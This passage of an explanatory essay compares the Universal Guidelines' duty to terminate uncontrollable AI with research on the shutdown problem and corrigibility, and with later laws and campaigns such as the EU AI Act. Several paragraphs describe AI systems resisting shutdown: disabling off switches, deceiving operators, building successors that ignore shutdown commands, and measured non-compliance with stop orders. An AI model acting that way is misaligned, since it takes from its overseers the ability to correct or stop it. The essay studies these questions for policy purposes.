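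Some philosophers think that researchers have overstated the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on might serve one goal and damage another. Anyone who argues that resistance would lead to catastrophe must also show that a system would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause one, even though a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. Thorstad adds that the technical remedies make systems perform substantially worse. These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable, but they matter less for principle 12, which covers a faulty benefits system as well as a catastrophic one. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current models usually stopped when told to. Overall non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6% in three test settings,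 but no model complied in every scenario.

### Where the two approaches differ

Principle 12 places a duty on the institution, whereas most of the technical work describes a desirable system without specifying who must build it. Soares and colleagues come closest to a rule for developers when they write that failure to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to abandon a project. That rule resembles the pre-launch assessment in principle 5 more than the duty in principle 12.

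The termination obligation also has a different trigger, since it begins only when human control is no longer possible. In the off-switch game, a rational human presses the switch whenever stopping is better than continuing, even if the robot is completely under control. A fully corrigible system should hardly ever trigger the obligation, because people could still correct it.

The clause is most useful for a system that accepts shutdown but not correction. If "control" means operational control, staff who have lost it must use the off switch they still have. Thornley's proposal would help because it aims for systems that accept shutdown, without requiring full corrigibility.

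An institution violates principle 12 if it keeps an uncontrollable system running, perhaps because termination would be expensive. In the technical research, a system fails if it disables its off switch, deceives its operators, shuts itself down needlessly or builds successors that ignore shutdown commands. OpenAI's training run of September 2026 doesn't fit either description neatly, because the automatic stop failed but staff ended the run.

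The clause assumes that shutdown works, while the technical work mostly assumes that someone will decide to press the switch. Nayebi states this second assumption openly, and the off-switch game includes it in the definition of a rational human. It is a large assumption to make about institutions. For example, a welfare agency might have an AI system that saves money by wrongly rejecting claims. If U measures value to the agency, U may well be positive, and a perfectly rational agency would let the system continue. The system would defer to the agency as its designers intended, but the claimants would be no better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with a second human for future work. Principle 12 addresses this conflict more directly, at least on paper, because it requires the agency to terminate a system it can no longer control, even if the system saves money.

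*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses a way to shut down an AI system without a person having to turn it off. Designers would make being turned off the system's main goal and arrange for it to shut down automatically once its general capability reached a certain level. One danger is that the system might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off. People would still have to choose the capability level and install the mechanism, so the proposal moves the human decision earlier.

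### A link through Stuart Russell

Rotenberg has made one connection with this research, in a textbook chapter on AI law written in 2023. He describes the Universal Guidelines and later asks whether humans will remain in control of the AI systems they create, citing *Human Compatible* (2019) by Russell, who also co-wrote the off-switch game paper. The chapter's reading list mentions Russell's proposal to build uncertainty into the aims of AI systems, which is the central idea of the game.

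The chapter is not evidence that Russell's work influenced the termination obligation, because it does not connect his book with the obligation, and both the book and the chapter appeared after the Guidelines. The drafters could have come across corrigibility by 2018, since the IEEE document on their reference list uses the term, but the list does not show which ideas they adopted. The Guidelines could not have influenced the papers by Soares and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which both came out earlier.

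## How later frameworks, laws and campaigns treated the duty

None of the laws and international agreements that followed the Universal Guidelines copies the termination obligation exactly, but several come close and some go further. Many give people the power to stop a system without obliging anyone to use it. Those that impose a duty to stop usually apply it when a system poses a risk to safety or rights, which is easier to establish than a complete loss of human control.

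### What the promoters asked for

In October 2018, EPIC asked the US National Science Foundation to formally adopt the Guidelines and enforce them in funding, research and deployment. The Foundation had opened its consultation after a petition from EPIC and several scientific societies. It funds a lot of American computer science, so enforcement could have meant attaching conditions to grants.

The same comments raise the possibility of terminating a system that people still control. EPIC wrote that if a system performs badly in a new setting, its operators may need to recalibrate it on new data, or somebody might argue for terminating it. EPIC also wanted benchmarks to show when a system's benefits no longer justify its costs. Neither passage creates a duty, but within days of the release EPIC, the main sponsor, was already treating termination as a response to problems other than loss of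 control.

Before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in 2023, CAIDP called for an obligation to terminate AI systems "no longer under human control". The demand takes up one line on *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page that collects the group's statements on the law, alongside demands for impact assessments, incident records and independent audits. The excerpts CAIDP published from its July 2021 statement on the Commission's proposal deal mostly with bans and do not mention termination. CAIDP may therefore have added the duty to its campaign later, although the full statement may have mentioned it.

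CAIDP's short phrase is broader than principle 12, which applies only when control is "no longer possible". A system can be out of control today even if an expensive repair would restore control next month. Under CAIDP's wording, the welfare agency with the uncorrectable benefit scores would have to stop using them while it negotiated a repair with the vendor. The group may only have been abbreviating, since it was writing a one-line demand rather than a draft article.

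In April 2025, CAIDP explicitly extended the duty to systems that "fail to uphold human rights". It told the Dutch data protection authority, which was consulting on what makes human intervention in algorithmic decisions meaningful, that there must be an obligation to terminate such systems as well as those that people can no longer control. CAIDP added that an algorithm should support decisions, not control them, and that a person's mere presence in the process is not enough.

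The human rights trigger is easier to apply than one based on loss of control, because courts and regulators have long experience of deciding whether somebody's rights have been violated and almost none of deciding whether control of a machine has become impossible. It would also cover a discriminatory system that its operator still controls. But CAIDP's sentence sets no threshold of severity. On a literal reading, one wrongful refusal of a benefit might be enough to end a system that serves millions of people, even if the agency could correct the error in a day. CAIDP presumably had more serious violations in mind. CAIDP also says in its comments that the obligation "has to be established", which suggests that it did not think existing law contained it.

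### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has no separate duty to terminate systems that people can no longer control. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems, including AI used for decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits, and AI that is a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it.

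The table compares four provisions, from the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 20*, *Article 26* and *Article 93*.

| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | Required or permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | None: it covers every such system | Must design the system so that people can oversee it and, as appropriate, intervene or halt it |
| Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
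| Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that use as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Must suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | A request from the European Commission | The Commission may ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Article 14 makes providers responsible for the means of shutdown, which the Universal Guidelines did not do. It refers to a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a system that adjusts hospital ventilators, that would presumably mean that patients keep breathing. The article also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This addresses a passive loss of control, in which staff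 could intervene but have stopped trying.

The article doesn't specify when anyone must press the button, however. Providers need to give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they need to build safeguards into the system itself only where technically feasible.

Articles 14 and 20 together come closest to the termination obligation. A high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee does not conform to Article 14, and Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately once it has reason to think the system does not conform. This threshold is much lower than the one in principle 12, because the provider need not wait until control is impossible. The remedy is milder, because the provider may repair the system instead of shutting it down permanently. That seems better than automatic termination if the repair happens quickly. The only guidance in Article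 20 on choosing between repair and withdrawal is the phrase "as appropriate".

Deployers have a clearer duty to stop under Article 26(5). If the welfare agency has reason to think that its scoring system may violate claimants' rights when used as instructed, it must suspend the system, even if it is still negotiating with the vendor. It does not have to show that anyone has lost control. But a suspension can end, and Article 26(5) does not specify what must happen first. The duty also does not cover risks that arise only when a deployer ignores the instructions, although ignoring them already breaches another part of the article.

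The strictest stop rule in Article 26 concerns police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images. If a judge or other competent authority rejects their request for authorisation, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data connected with it. Because an outside authority makes the decision, the police cannot argue that the condition hasn't been met. Principle 12 leaves the institution to judge for itself whether it has lost control.

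None of the high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Articles 14, 20 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, probably including ventilator controllers.

The Act's rules do not apply to a high-risk system that a company put on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without being subject to the Act's duty to suspend it. On this point the Act is considerably weaker than the memorandum to the Universal Guidelines, which stressed obligations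 that last as long as a system runs.

It is stronger on enforcement than the Guidelines, which have none. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order the operators it supervises to take corrective action. If they refuse, the Office can impose penalties for each day of delay, capped at 5% of average daily income or turnover.

### General-purpose models

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which other companies build into many products. The most capable ones count as posing "systemic risk", which their providers must assess and reduce. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: loss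 of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

Loss of control is treated here as a risk to estimate in advance, whereas principle 12, the termination obligation, treats it as an event that has already happened. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable must reduce it and assess the model again. Samwald and colleagues also list withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among the possible responses, and they include risks that a provider can foresee will soon become unacceptable. The October 2018 draft of principle 12 had a similar early trigger, which the final version dropped.

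The code covers very few institutions, and the welfare agency and the hospital are not among them. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic risk rules. Some civil-society critics thought the drafters had the wrong priorities. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, warned that a faulty code could undermine the Act. The final code's compulsory list includes loss of control but not discrimination, although providers are still expected to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. CAIDP's Dutch comments had raised human rights and loss of control together.

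Article 93 allows the Commission to request a recall but does not require it to. Before any request, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission may accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. A recall would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. The 2026 regulation touches on this problem in its new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. When users get around a provider's safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system (for example, as open source). Legislators thus accepted that a developer who has given up control can do less afterwards, without concluding that it should have kept control.

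### International agreements and US federal agencies

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD revised it in May 2024, adding that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour.

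"Undesired behaviour" is a very low threshold that most software would meet at some point. It is tolerable because the provision calls only for the ability to respond, and because overriding or repairing a system may be enough. The word "safely" also covers the risk that a shutdown itself causes harm, which principle 12 does not address. The OECD principles apply to everyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including organisations that deploy or operate one. They are not legally binding, though the OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to carry out.

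The Universal Guidelines may have indirectly influenced the OECD's provision on override and decommissioning, but the timing counts against a direct link. Rotenberg addressed the OECD about the Guidelines in 2018, and the OECD adopted its principles seven months after the Guidelines appeared, but it added this provision five years later. The OECD attributes the 2024 revision to technological and policy developments, including generative AI, and describes this change as a response to safety concerns, without mentioning the Guidelines. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence because engineers have long wanted ways to stop dangerous machines.

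UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, accepts that people may cede control to AI systems in limited contexts, as long as people make that decision and remain responsible for the results. It therefore rejects the assumption that human accountability requires continuous control, on which principle 12 of the Universal Guidelines seems to depend. The memorandum to the Guidelines presumes such control. The Recommendation lists termination as a stage in a system's life cycle. Its rule against using AI where the environmental harm would be disproportionate is unrelated to control.

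The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, binding on the states that ratify it. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that assesses the need and decides against a ban has complied. The article applies to kinds of use, such as a form of surveillance, whereas principle 12 of the Universal Guidelines applies to an individual system that humans can no longer control.

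The rule closest in structure to principle 12 is in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum was meant to speed up the US government's use of AI, but it requires federal agencies to stop using a "high-impact" system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. High-impact systems are those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Like principle 12, the rule imposes a duty to stop when a remedy is impossible, but the remedy is mitigating risk rather than restoring human control.

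A federal benefits agency would probably find the memorandum's rule easier to apply than principle 12. It could check whether claimants were still wrongly losing money after every available fix, without having to decide what counts as human control. But the agency judges its own system, and its chief AI officer can waive some of the required safeguards, for example where they would seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not bind private companies, and it excludes national security systems, where a loss of control might do the most damage.

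### Surveys of AI principles

Scholars have compared dozens of AI frameworks, but their categories make a termination duty hard to find. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues reviewed 36 documents, including the Universal Guidelines, for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to PrivacyTools' copy of a Wikipedia article, they sorted the contents into eight themes: human control of technology, accountability, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, professional responsibility and human values.

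Principle 12, the termination obligation, could go under at least three of the themes Fjeld and colleagues used. The memorandum calls it a statement of accountability, it applies when humans can no longer control a system, and EPIC presented it to the National Science Foundation as a safety measure. Within the human control theme, Fjeld and colleagues had separate categories for human review of automated decisions and the ability to opt out of them, and put more general statements in a catch-all category. The termination obligation would fit only the catch-all category.

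Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), examined 84 documents and found eleven principles, such as transparency, responsibility, and freedom and autonomy. Neither human control nor termination is among the eleven. Surveys like this one are designed to find common ground, so they group unusual clauses under broader headings, and their totals can't show how many frameworks contain a duty to shut systems down. For example, a survey can count both a document that asks for a person to review loan decisions and one that requires a bank to end an uncontrollable lending system as support for human control.

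### Civil-society texts of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, campaigners were mostly concerned with much more powerful systems than those the preamble to the Guidelines describes. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. Because doubt about future control is enough to trigger the ban, the statement is closer to principle 5 of the Guidelines, which stops risky projects before launch, than to principle 12.

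The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 also calls for people to have the authority and ability to override AI systems, and for powerful systems to have an off switch that their operators can use promptly. Like the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, these measures would give an institution the power to shut down a system, but it would take a further rule, like principle 12, to require an institution to shut down an uncontrollable system that it preferred to keep running for profit.

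The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its organisers included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. The campaign's explanatory material includes a "termination principle" among its examples of possible limits and credits it to the Universal Guidelines. The principle prohibits developing an AI system that people could not immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of it.

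The campaign's red line changed the duty considerably. It allows a system to be built only if there is a working way to terminate it. This avoids requiring an institution to shut down something it can no longer influence. The red line would also severely restrict the release of model weights, because a developer cannot recall them. But it drops the instruction to carry out the termination, so a company could comply by maintaining a working off switch and never using it. The call's signatories did not endorse this wording, which appears among the examples and not in the short text they signed.
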